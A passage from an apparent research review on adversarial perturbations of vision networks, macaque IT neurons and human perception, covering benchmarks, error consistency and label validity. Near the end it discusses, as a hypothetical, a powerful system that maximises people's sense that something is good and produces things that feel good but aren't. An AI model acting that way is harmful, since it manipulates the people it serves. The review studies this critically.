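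Adversarial training may not be the only way to make such models more stable. In the conference abstract, it made the models more robust but worse at predicting brain responses, although the later paper found similar accuracy for robust and ordinary models. McNeal and colleagues changed the readout, which maps the network's features to predicted brain responses. Making each prediction depend on only a few features improved robustness by up to 51% with no loss of accuracy. Part of the fragility therefore comes from the readout.

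## Whether small perturbations change what people see

In the recordings from macaque IT, perturbations with an L2 size of about 4 could make a site fire as strongly for a non-preferred image as for its preferred category, yet a perturbed dog still looks like a dog to a person. Guo and colleagues consider two explanations: human perception may be less stable than it seems, or the neurons' errors may be corrected before they affect perception. They suggest that the IT population as a whole might correct the errors of its members, or that a later brain area might do so when it reads out the object's identity.

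### How a population of neurons could protect perception

The simplest form of correction is averaging. Suppose a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the response of unit $i$ by $g_i\cdot\delta$, where the gradient $g_i$ lists how strongly the response depends on each colour value. Suppose also that every gradient has length $g$. The best attack of L2 size $\epsilon$ on one unit points along that unit's gradient and changes its response by $g\epsilon$.

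Now suppose a later stage reads the average response of $N$ units. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. If these are all at right angles to one another, its length is

$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\right\rVert=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{N g^2}=\frac{g}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The best attack on the average therefore moves it by only $g\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 units, this is a tenth of the change the same budget produces in one unit, because the attacker must divide the budget among 100 unrelated directions.

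If all the gradients point the same way, the average moves as far as a single unit does and the protection vanishes. For cases in between, let $c$ be the average cosine of the angle between two units' gradients, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they align. The length is then

$$g\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

| Average cosine | Movement of the average of 100 units, relative to one unit | Movement of the average of 10,000 units, relative to one unit |
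|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a slight alignment limits the protection. With an average cosine of 0.01, 10,000 units do no better than 100 independent ones.

Averaging also helps only if the units respond alike to the categories in ordinary pictures but differ in the faint patterns that an attacker exploits. If each of 100 such units fires 40 more spikes per second for cats than for trucks, so does their average, while an attack that could change one unit's rate by 30 changes the average by 3. If the units' responses to cats and trucks were unrelated, averaging would shrink the useful difference between the categories as much as it shrinks the attack. Units can meet both conditions because photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small shared part of the units' gradients can carry a strong signal.

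In the 2025 recordings from three monkeys, perturbations could raise the firing of chosen IT sites while changing the others little, so the gradients of those sites can't all point the same way. However, the researchers had looked for perturbations with few side effects. To measure how closely the gradients align, they would have to compute the strongest attack on each site without that restriction and record how the other sites respond.

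A more direct test would attack a decoder, a program that reads the object's category from many sites. If the gradients are at right angles, the perturbation needed to change the decoder's output should grow roughly with the square root of the number of sites. If the gradients align, adding sites should make no difference. Recording for longer than 170 milliseconds would show whether the population recovers, and having the monkey report the category would show whether the remaining error affects its choices.

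### Why some human vulnerability is likely

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that human perception is completely stable. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it sometimes fails on noisy images.

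A flat boundary between two categories illustrates the argument. When random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ is added to every colour value, only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can change the answer. That part also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, however many colour values there are. If the noise causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary must be $2.33\sigma$ away. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise in a 224-pixel colour image has an L2 size of about 38.8, but a perturbation aimed straight at the boundary needs a size of only 0.23.

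The argument is harder to apply to people, who might make mistakes because their attention lapses or their neurons are noisy, regardless of the noise pattern in the image. Experimenters could check this by showing people each noisy picture many times. If certain noise patterns reliably cause errors and others don't, the image noise is responsible and the argument applies.

### Errors after a brief glimpse

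Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations on ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. They also placed a filter in front of the networks to imitate the eye's blurrier vision away from the centre of gaze.

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that limited further processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an L-infinity limit of 32/255, which allows an L2 size of up to 48.7 and was large enough for people to notice them. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation kept its strength and texture but no longer lined up with the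 object.

People made more errors with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include all seven of the earlier researchers, estimate the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their task and the number of participants in each group match those in the earlier paper, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment.

A further condition tested whether the perturbations did more than degrade the image. People had to choose between cat and dog when shown a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, that the researchers had perturbed towards one of the two. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 40/255, which allows an L2 size of up to 60.9. People chose the intended animal more often than chance, so the perturbation must have carried some information about it. The bias was clear in fast answers but not in slow ones.

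Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often broke up an object's edges with mid-frequency patterns, strengthened other edges, or changed the texture. These observations were informal, so they don't show that the effect depended on the human channel.

### Guessing what a network sees

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could anticipate a network's mistakes. Five of its eight experiments used "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In one experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label for a pattern and a random alternative, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. When participants had to choose from 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

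The 88% figure makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that participants counted as agreeing with the network if they matched just two of the 48 labels, and that half of those who matched only one also counted. By this rule, 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched about 10% of the labels, compared with 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 people in two versions of the experiment matched even half.

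Dujmović and colleagues then gave people four labels that all suited the visible pattern. For a bright orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. People were evidently using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely answers, whereas the network had picked one label from 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

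Fooling images also can't be used to test whether a small change alters perception, because there is no original photograph to compare them with. Zhou and Firestone did test photographs perturbed in only one corner, and people preferred the network's label to a random one about 73% of the time. However, the altered pixels sometimes looked like a small version of the object the network named, so a person could recognise a tiny jaguar in the corner and still see the daisy in the middle as a daisy.

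### Slight biases with unlimited viewing

To measure much weaker effects, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given object. One might be an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the other the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". Since both clearly show an omelette, the original object can't determine the answer, and even a faint influence of the perturbation can change the choice.

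The L-infinity budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, which allow L2 sizes of up to 3.0 and 24.3, respectively, in a 224-pixel image. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. Averaged over all budgets, they chose the version that the networks favoured about 53% to 57% of the time. At the smallest budget in the omelette-style experiment, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

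The bias is small but real. The researchers asked about each target category with the same pair of pictures, and people's choices changed with the question, so they weren't simply choosing the more distorted picture.

A simple model shows how far 52% is from a changed percept. Suppose a viewer forms an impression of how cat-like each version looks, each impression varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer chooses the higher one. If the true difference is $d$, the chance of choosing the more cat-like version is

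$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 52% corresponds to a difference of 0.07, and 85.3% to a difference of 1.48. Now suppose a dog in an ordinary photograph lies 3 standard deviations from the point at which the viewer would call it a cat. A shift of 0.07 would raise the error rate from 0.13% to 0.17%, which nobody would notice. In line with this, participants made few errors when they had to classify single perturbed pictures, even at 16/255.

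The perturbations that influenced people most tended to follow the edges of objects. People found perturbations from a network with self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers, more convincing than those from an equally accurate convolutional network. The self-attention network had a slightly stronger shape bias, and its perturbations contained more edges. But the correlation between edge strength and people's preference was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the variation between pictures.

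### Perturbations that change the reported category

Yuan and colleagues showed people the same altered faces they had used to attack macaque neurons. Participants saw each picture for at least a second and decided whether it showed a human or a monkey face. At the largest perturbation size, an L2 norm of 43 across all three colour channels, the attack computed on the fitted model of macaque neurons made people label 64% of the human faces as monkeys.

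Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found larger effects with smaller perturbations. They attacked ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training and showed the resulting images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. Participants chose from nine kinds of animal, including dogs, frogs and crabs.

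Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect, but those computed on a network trained with an L2 budget of 3 had a much larger one. At a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations were chosen to produce a particular new category, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a random photograph of the target animal had no such effect at this size. With photographs from the internet and social media, people still picked the intended animal 55% of the time.

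Gaziv and colleagues also tested the same pictures on a second network with the same design and adversarial training. People needed perturbations only about twice as large as this network did to reach the same error rate. The true difference in robustness may be even smaller, because the attack was designed on a closely related network.

| Experiment | Task | Viewing time | L2 size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
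| Elsayed and colleagues | Choose between two categories | 63–71 ms, then masks | Up to 48.7 | Errors 4–9 points above the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | Choose the more cat-like of two versions | Unlimited | Up to 3.0 | 52%, with chance at 50% |
| Yuan and colleagues, human to monkey face | Human or monkey? | 1–1.5 s | 41.7 | Half the faces change category |
| Yuan and colleagues, monkey to human face | Human or monkey? | 1–1.5 s | 35.7 | Half the faces change category |
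| Yuan and colleagues, noise to human face | Face or not? | 1–1.5 s | 12.7, extrapolated | Half the patterns look like faces |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Choose from nine animals | 200 ms | 30 | 90% leave the original category; 60% choose the target |

All sizes are on the scale of a 224-pixel colour image. The figure for noise patterns is probably low because people readily see faces in random shapes, and the instruction to look for a face may have encouraged this.

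### Whether the visual system corrects errors over time

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback within the visual system might protect people who have longer to look. Signals from later areas can return to earlier ones, but this takes time, and a brief glimpse followed by a mask may prevent it. They also noted that longer viewing might not make people more robust to all attacks, since perturbations might fail only because they were designed on networks without feedback.

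Later experiments found effects that persist with longer viewing. Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found that the effect changed little. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time in the cat and dog task, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, although some of this difference may arise because upright perturbations hide important parts of the animal. A slow correction may still remove the effects of much smaller perturbations, such as those used on IT neurons, and fail only against large ones.

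Yuan and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether later brain areas correct errors in IT. If they do, people should be harder to fool than a classifier that reads IT neurons directly. But people were easier to fool with human faces altered to look like monkeys. The attack that worked best on people fooled them on 64% of pictures and the neural classifier on only 19%. Pictures that fooled the classifier also tended to fool people, about as consistently as the disagreement between individuals allowed.

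This is weak evidence against later correction. The classifier used a small sample of neurons and was trained only on unaltered faces, so it may have used the neurons' activity differently than the rest of the brain does. The neurons also came from monkeys, which may tell the two kinds of face apart by different features than people do.

The perturbation sizes in these experiments also limit how much protection averaging could provide. Suppose a perturbation of size 4 overturns one unit's preference, and perception depends on the average of 10,000 units whose gradients are at right angles to one another. Changing perception would then take a perturbation of about 400, more than the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. But a perturbation of 30 was enough to change most answers. That is 7.5 times as large as 4, and averaging about 56 such units would give the same protection.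 The comparison is crude because it combines two species and two measures of success. But if perception averages over a large population of neurons, their gradients probably partly align.

### An attack or a drawing of the new object

A large enough perturbation can change what people see by adding a different object to the image. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that, above an L2 size of about 20, an attacker can paste in the new object without using a model of vision.

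According to Gaziv and colleagues, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. Replacing a fraction $f$ of one photograph with the same part of another therefore changes it by about $130\sqrt{f}$, so a perturbation of L2 size $\epsilon$ can replace a square patch about $224\,\epsilon/130$ pixels wide.

| L2 budget | Width of the patch in a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 pixels |
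| 10 | 17 pixels |
| 20 | 34 pixels |
| 30 | 52 pixels |

A patch 52 pixels wide has room for a recognisable small animal, though viewers would probably notice both it and the original animal. The perturbations that changed people's answers at a size of 30 must have altered the image more efficiently, perhaps by reusing the original animal's outline, but that could still count as drawing. The failure of blending doesn't rule out drawing, because a faint copy of a random photograph is a poor way to draw a cat. A better control would have an artist alter the image within the same size limit.

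Whether such a change counts as an attack depends on what the picture shows afterwards. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial image as one that causes a mistake, and they judge mistakes by the category people assigned to the original picture. They consider this fair because their perturbations generally didn't change what people saw when they had unlimited time to look. If everyone still sees a cat after a long look, it is hard to call them wrong. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who tries to fool people without a time limit will need another way to establish the right answer.

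By this standard, the errors people made after brief glimpses are good evidence that they can be fooled, but the category changes found by Gaziv and colleagues are ambiguous. Participants had to choose one of nine buttons, so they could not report a dog with strange markings or an animal that looked like both a dog and a cat. Asking them to describe the images in their own words, with unlimited viewing time, would show whether the original animal was still visible. Yuan and colleagues found that blending with a photograph of the target worked best for turning monkey faces into human ones and noise into faces, so in those two cases the attack largely consisted of drawing the target into the image. Their result for turning human faces into monkey faces is more interesting, because the fitted model did better than blending.

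Perturbation sizes between 3 and 30 are the most informative. A perturbation of 3 is too small to draw a recognisable animal, but it produced only a slight bias. A perturbation of 30 is large enough to draw one. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people began to choose the intended category more than 10% of the time at a size of about 9, which would be hard to explain by pasting. But the same ranking includes values far outside the range of sizes it supposedly covers, so the estimate needs checking. People's own descriptions of pictures perturbed by 5 to 20 would be the best evidence on whether they are vulnerable to changes too small to redraw the object.

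### Why attacks on people give lower bounds

Researchers have to compute adversarial attacks on people, like those on neurons, using a substitute model, so the effect they measure is only a lower bound on how much a perturbation of that size can change perception.

The choice of substitute network can greatly change the result. At an L2 size of 30, perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 seemed to have almost no effect on people's answers, while those made with an adversarially trained one changed about 90% of them. An experimenter who had tried only the ordinary network would have concluded that human perception was highly robust. A network trained with a budget of 10 was less effective than one trained with a budget of 3, so stronger adversarial training isn't always better.

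None of the networks in this comparison had been trained on people's answers to its own attacks. Guo and colleagues suggest retraining a model on such answers, as they did with the neurons' responses. They could also fit a separate model to each person, because a perturbation that works on the average viewer may not be the most effective one for any individual.

### Image changes that networks ignore and people don't

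Adversarial perturbations show which small image changes have a large effect. Model metamers test whether large changes that matter to people leave a network's response unchanged. Metamers are physically different images that produce the same response in an observer, and model metamers produce the same response in a chosen layer of a network.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues adjusted noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural image. If the network and people ignored the same changes, people should recognise the same object in the resulting image, called a metamer. However, metamers for late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people.

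Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, which fits the finding that perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people more. But people still recognised the metamers less well than the networks did, and a network's resistance to attack didn't reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Other networks also had trouble recognising the metamers that people couldn't, so each network seems to be insensitive to some changes that affect both people and other networks. A network could share many of people's sensitivities to small perturbations and still respond to an image that looks like noise to people as it would to a photograph of a dog.

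## What the findings imply for human robustness as a target

People who build robust networks can copy the design of human vision, use human performance as a target score, or use people's judgments to decide which changes should not change an image's label. Copying the design is worthwhile only if human vision resists attacks better than the network that copies it. A target score is useful only if it stays fixed while networks improve. People can still be the best authority on what a picture shows even if they can be fooled when they see it only briefly.

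### A design to copy

Training ordinary networks to imitate brain recordings made them more robust. Guo and colleagues found that single IT sites were about ten times less sensitive to attack than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, so an ordinary network can gain a lot by becoming more like IT. However, the sites were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks, so copying individual sites would probably add little to those networks' robustness.

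Imitation also doesn't guarantee that a network acquires the brain's sensitivity. Guidance matches responses to ordinary pictures, which hardly constrain what happens in the directions an attacker uses. To copy the sensitivity itself, training would need the neurons' response $r$ to each picture before and after a perturbation, and would penalise any difference between the neurons' change and the change in the network's prediction $f$:

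$$\big\lVert\,[f(x+\delta)-f(x)]-[r(x+\delta)-r(x)]\,\big\rVert_2^2$$

Guo and colleagues came close to this when they retrained their model on the neurons' responses to its own attacks. But they started from an adversarially trained network, so we can't tell how much of the model's robustness came from the recordings. They also found that the layer most similar to IT lies deeper in networks trained with larger perturbation budgets. If one fixed layer is matched to IT throughout training, it may therefore become the wrong layer as the network grows more robust.

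If later brain areas correct the errors of single sites by reading many together, the property worth copying is how the sites combine, which matching each site separately could miss. To set a population-level target, researchers would first attack a decoder that reads many IT sites at once and find the perturbation size that changes half of its answers. They would then attack a decoder that reads the same number of units in an adversarially trained network, also through a fitted model rather than the network's own gradient. Otherwise, the comparison would overstate the neurons' robustness. If the neural decoder withstood larger perturbations, researchers could train a network to reproduce its output on both clean and perturbed pictures.

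Such an experiment may need less recording time per picture than the original, because an attack on a decoder tests every site at once. Guo and colleagues targeted one site with each attack, so the 882 pictures they showed at each perturbation size on their last day came to 42 per site.

### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

If resemblance to biological vision protected networks in general, the networks that resemble it most would resist attacks best. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* on 118 networks, using Brain-Score, a library of benchmarks that compare networks with brains and people. The published version extends the test to 144 networks and 105 benchmarks.

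The neural benchmarks compare a network's responses with recordings from brain areas such as V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and errors with people's, and the engineering benchmarks measure its performance on distorted or unusual pictures. Hoak and colleagues averaged each network's scores within each group of benchmarks and compared the averages with its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows how much of the variance in robust accuracy each average explained.

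| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the largest budget, which is only a quarter of the common 4/255, none of the relationships is statistically significant. Overall resemblance to human vision is therefore a poor guide to robustness. Many of the behavioural benchmarks, which include the error-consistency tests, even correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

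Some individual benchmarks did better. In the 2025 version, Hoak and colleagues report that the six benchmarks most positively correlated with robust accuracy all measured selectivity towards texture. Three of the benchmarks the paper names use pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and a network scores higher on them by following shape, although the paper's conclusion describes the six as measuring a preference for texture over shape. Two others compare a network's responses to textures with those of neurons in V1 and V2. So more robust networks tended to process textures more like those neurons do, and to choose shape when shape and texture conflicted. The published version describes the best predictors at the largest budget as benchmarks of texture or shape.

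Hoak and colleagues suggest optimising networks for these benchmarks to make them robust, but the correlations may just reflect adversarial training. Adversarial training makes networks robust and also strengthens their shape bias, as it did in the series of ResNet-50s, and some of the 144 networks were trained this way. When the researchers arranged all the networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, as they would if they shared a training method. Repeating the analysis without the adversarially trained networks would show whether any correlation remains. The correlations are also modest, since even a value of 0.4, the end of the study's plotted scale, explains only 16% of the variance.

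The benchmarks included several measures of how V1 neurons are tuned to spatial frequency. Hoak and colleagues don't identify any of these as a strong predictor of robustness, which fits other evidence that frequency preference explains little of it.

Hoak and colleagues had to exclude all seven networks with a simulated V1 because AutoAttack couldn't run properly on networks that alter or hide their gradients. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the robustness of these networks. This is a reason for caution, but the failed test didn't measure the networks' accuracy, and the original experiment took precautions against unreliable gradients. An attack designed for noisy networks would show how much of the robustness is real.

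### A score to reach

Error consistency rewards a network for succeeding and failing on the same pictures as people. Wolff and colleagues worked out the highest score any network could get on the model-vs-human benchmark, using only the record of which pictures each person got right. Let $p$ be the network's accuracy, $q_j$ the accuracy of person $j$, and $r_j$ the share of pictures that both get right. Error consistency with that person is then

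$$\kappa_j=\frac{2\,(r_j-p\,q_j)}{p+q_j-2\,p\,q_j}$$

For a fixed number of correct answers, $p$ is fixed and only $r_j$ can change. The best choice is therefore to be right on the pictures that most people got right, weighting each person slightly differently. Wolff and colleagues repeated the calculation for every possible number of correct answers in every condition, then combined the conditions. The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, and reaching it requires an accuracy of 0.67.

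That ceiling is well above the average error consistency of 0.43 between people, because a network can match what people have in common without copying anyone's individual mistakes. Suppose three people see ten pictures. All of them fail on pictures 1 and 2, and each fails on one more that the other two get right. Any two people then have an error consistency of 0.52, while a network that fails only on pictures 1 and 2 has an error consistency of 0.74 with each of them. Real networks may be unable to get near 0.674, though, because some of the agreement within a small group of people is luck that can't be predicted from the pictures.

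The highest possible error consistency falls as a network's accuracy rises above human accuracy. The table shows this maximum for a network compared with a single person who is right on 72% of pictures, the human average on the benchmark. The values are for a network that makes only mistakes that the person also makes, so $r_j = q_j$.

| Network's accuracy | Highest possible error consistency |
|---|---|
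| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 |

The benchmark averages over many people and conditions, so its exact frontier differs, but the reason for the decline is the same. A network that surpasses people must avoid some of the mistakes they make, and this lowers its score even if all its remaining mistakes are ones people also make.

A network could surpass human accuracy by using the same features as people with less noise and no lapses of attention, and it would still lose error consistency. Wolff and colleagues think the conflict goes deeper because a network with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't, but the arithmetic doesn't imply this. To find out which features a network uses, researchers would have to compare perturbations or masking channels instead of counting shared errors.

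The conflict already affects current models. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, scores 0.80 for accuracy on the benchmark but only 0.26 for error consistency. Wolff and colleagues also note that models now outperform people on some distortions, citing LAION-C, a benchmark that Li, Klein and colleagues introduced in 2025 for models trained on web-scale data. Models have also been reported to beat people under frequency noise, so human accuracy is no longer a safe upper limit for distorted pictures. However, the people in model-vs-human saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so a network that outperforms them may not outperform people who have longer to look.

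Adversarial attacks are different, because networks were still far behind people in the most thorough comparison. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on CIFAR10 that scored 93.68% on clean pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The accuracy under attack was a record at the time, about three points above the previous best.

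Before training this network, they had trained many others of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of artificial training pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula helped them choose the record network's size and the amount of training data. In its simplest form, with perfect training pictures, the predicted loss for a network with $N$ weights and $D$ training pictures is

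$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. Converted to accuracy, the formula predicts a plateau near 90%. Reaching that plateau by scale alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would run for about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

To compare people with the network, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had misclassified. On average, they got about 64% right. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all the other 7,371 pictures right, which gives a human accuracy of 90.46%.

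The match with the predicted plateau is striking, but it may be a coincidence. The plateau is an extrapolation, and the human figure comes from three people who knew the project. The researchers also computed the attacks on the network, and they acknowledge that the human figure doesn't show how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them.

The human score also depends on which network is attacked. Perturbations made for ordinary networks barely affect people, so people would score close to their clean accuracy on pictures that reduce such a network's accuracy to almost zero. Perturbations made for robust networks affect people much more. As networks improve, attacks on them may therefore lower the human score too, and a network could close part of the gap without getting better at the task. A fair comparison would need one attack optimised for people and another for the network, at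 the same budget, but nobody has a good enough model of human vision to compute the attack on people.

### A judge of what should stay the same

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the label of the original picture. This assumes that no perturbation within the budget could change what people see in the picture. If one does, the test gives the network credit for an answer that should have changed.

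Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such failures in MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They changed the digit while trying to keep the network's answer the same, whereas ordinary adversarial perturbations change the answer but not the digit. For each picture, their program searched for a similar picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limits on perturbation size allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

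Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new label.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.4 | Program | 37% |
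| Each pixel by at most 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The large difference between the last two rows shows that the program missed many ways to change a digit, so its success rates are lower bounds.

One of the networks they tested was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 examples at that budget, it matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. Its agreement with people fell to 12% on the handmade examples. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the network keeps its answer, which can still be wrong.

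Robust networks did worse on this test than an ordinary one. Among the program's examples that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33%, while those of a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched on none. These percentages rest on only about 20 digits, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across networks trained with a range of budgets. Networks trained against larger perturbations were less likely to change their label when the digit had really changed.

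A budget of 0.4 is about 25 times the common ImageNet budget of 4/255, so these results don't show that ordinary ImageNet tests are invalid. But the same problem will appear at any perturbation size large enough to change what an object is. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of only 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird recognizable. A network that ignores every change of that size will therefore fail to recognize the pineapple.

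To solve this, a better measure of distance would have to place every picture closer to all pictures that share its label than to any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that such a measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Given one labelled example of each category, a program could measure the distance from a new picture to each example and copy the label of the nearest. By definition, that label would always be right. Researchers therefore can't replace the human judge with a formula unless they have already solved the recognition problem.

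Bartoldson and colleagues found that changed labels already affect a standard benchmark. They combined the three people's answers with those of GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. They called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four named the original category, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

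Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points. The change therefore doesn't support Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that networks are closer to human performance than researchers had thought.

The correction is also one-sided, because nobody checked the 7,371 attacked pictures on which the network kept the original label. If an attack changed the object in some of those, the network made the kind of mistake Tramèr and colleagues describe, but the benchmark counted it as a success. Asking people to label a random sample of these pictures would show how often this happens.

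Bartoldson and colleagues also argue that making networks more human-like won't solve adversarial robustness, since the pictures that fool the best networks fool people too. Whether this is right depends on how the correct answer is defined. A network that classifies pictures exactly as people do will fail on every picture altered enough to look like something else if the original label counts as correct, but it will make no mistake on those pictures if the correct answer is what people decide after a careful look.

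People's weakness after a brief glimpse matters little when their judgements set the correct answers for a test. An experimenter can give several viewers unlimited time, let them answer that they can't tell, and leave out any picture they disagree on. Their careful judgement may differ from the early response of IT neurons, so a network that copied only that response, even perfectly, could fail the test.

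### From visual neurons to concepts such as "good"

The neuron results have also prompted an argument about machines and human values. It starts from the finding that IT sites are about as sensitive to attack as units in adversarially trained networks. Because the cerebral cortex has a broadly similar structure everywhere, a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as their visual concept of "dog". Networks can already match the robustness of the visual concept, so a machine could hold a concept such as "good" at least as robustly as a person does.

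The conclusion may be true, but the recordings give it very little support. They measured single sites, and no single site is a monkey's concept of a dog. No one yet knows whether the whole population of sites is equally easy to fool. If the population is much more robust, a model that matched the robustness of individual sites would not match that of the concept.

The inference from vision to the rest of the cortex is weaker still, because similar structure doesn't imply similar robustness. The ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but training made their units differ in sensitivity by a factor of ten or more. People learn what "good" means and what dogs look like from very different experiences, so the two concepts could differ in robustness even if the brain tissue behind them were identical.

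It is also unclear what equal robustness would mean for an abstract concept. For pictures, the budget limits how much the pixels can change, but there is no agreed measure of a small change to a moral situation. Changing "with her consent" to "without her consent" adds three letters and can turn a good act into a bad one, while changing every name and place may make no moral difference. A limit on the number of changed letters would fail for the same reason that the L2 norm fails on the goldfinch and the pineapple.

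Adversarial training needs a correct label for every perturbed example. With images, researchers reuse the original label, which is usually still correct because the perturbations are kept small. To train a model on the concept "good" this way, they would need someone to judge the altered cases, and even people who label dog pictures the same way often disagree about right and wrong.

A machine's concept could be as stable as a person's and still be wrong. The certified digit network, for example, had a proven guarantee of stability but disagreed with people on 88% of the handmade digits.

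The same result can also support a more pessimistic argument. Perturbed pictures drove IT sites more strongly than pictures from the sites' preferred categories did, even though the perturbed pictures still didn't show those categories. By analogy, a powerful system that tried to maximise people's sense that something is good might produce things that feel good to them but aren't. This argument relies on the same untested steps from visual neurons to values as the optimistic one, so the recordings support it no better.

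Consulting many people might protect against such manipulation if each person had different weaknesses, as averaging protects a population of neurons whose gradients point in different directions. In vision, people share at least some weaknesses. The perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues computed weren't tailored to individuals, but at an L2 size of 30 they still led viewers to choose the intended animal 60% of the time. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on moral judgements, with a stated limit on how far a case may change and careful judges to decide whether the change alters its moral character.
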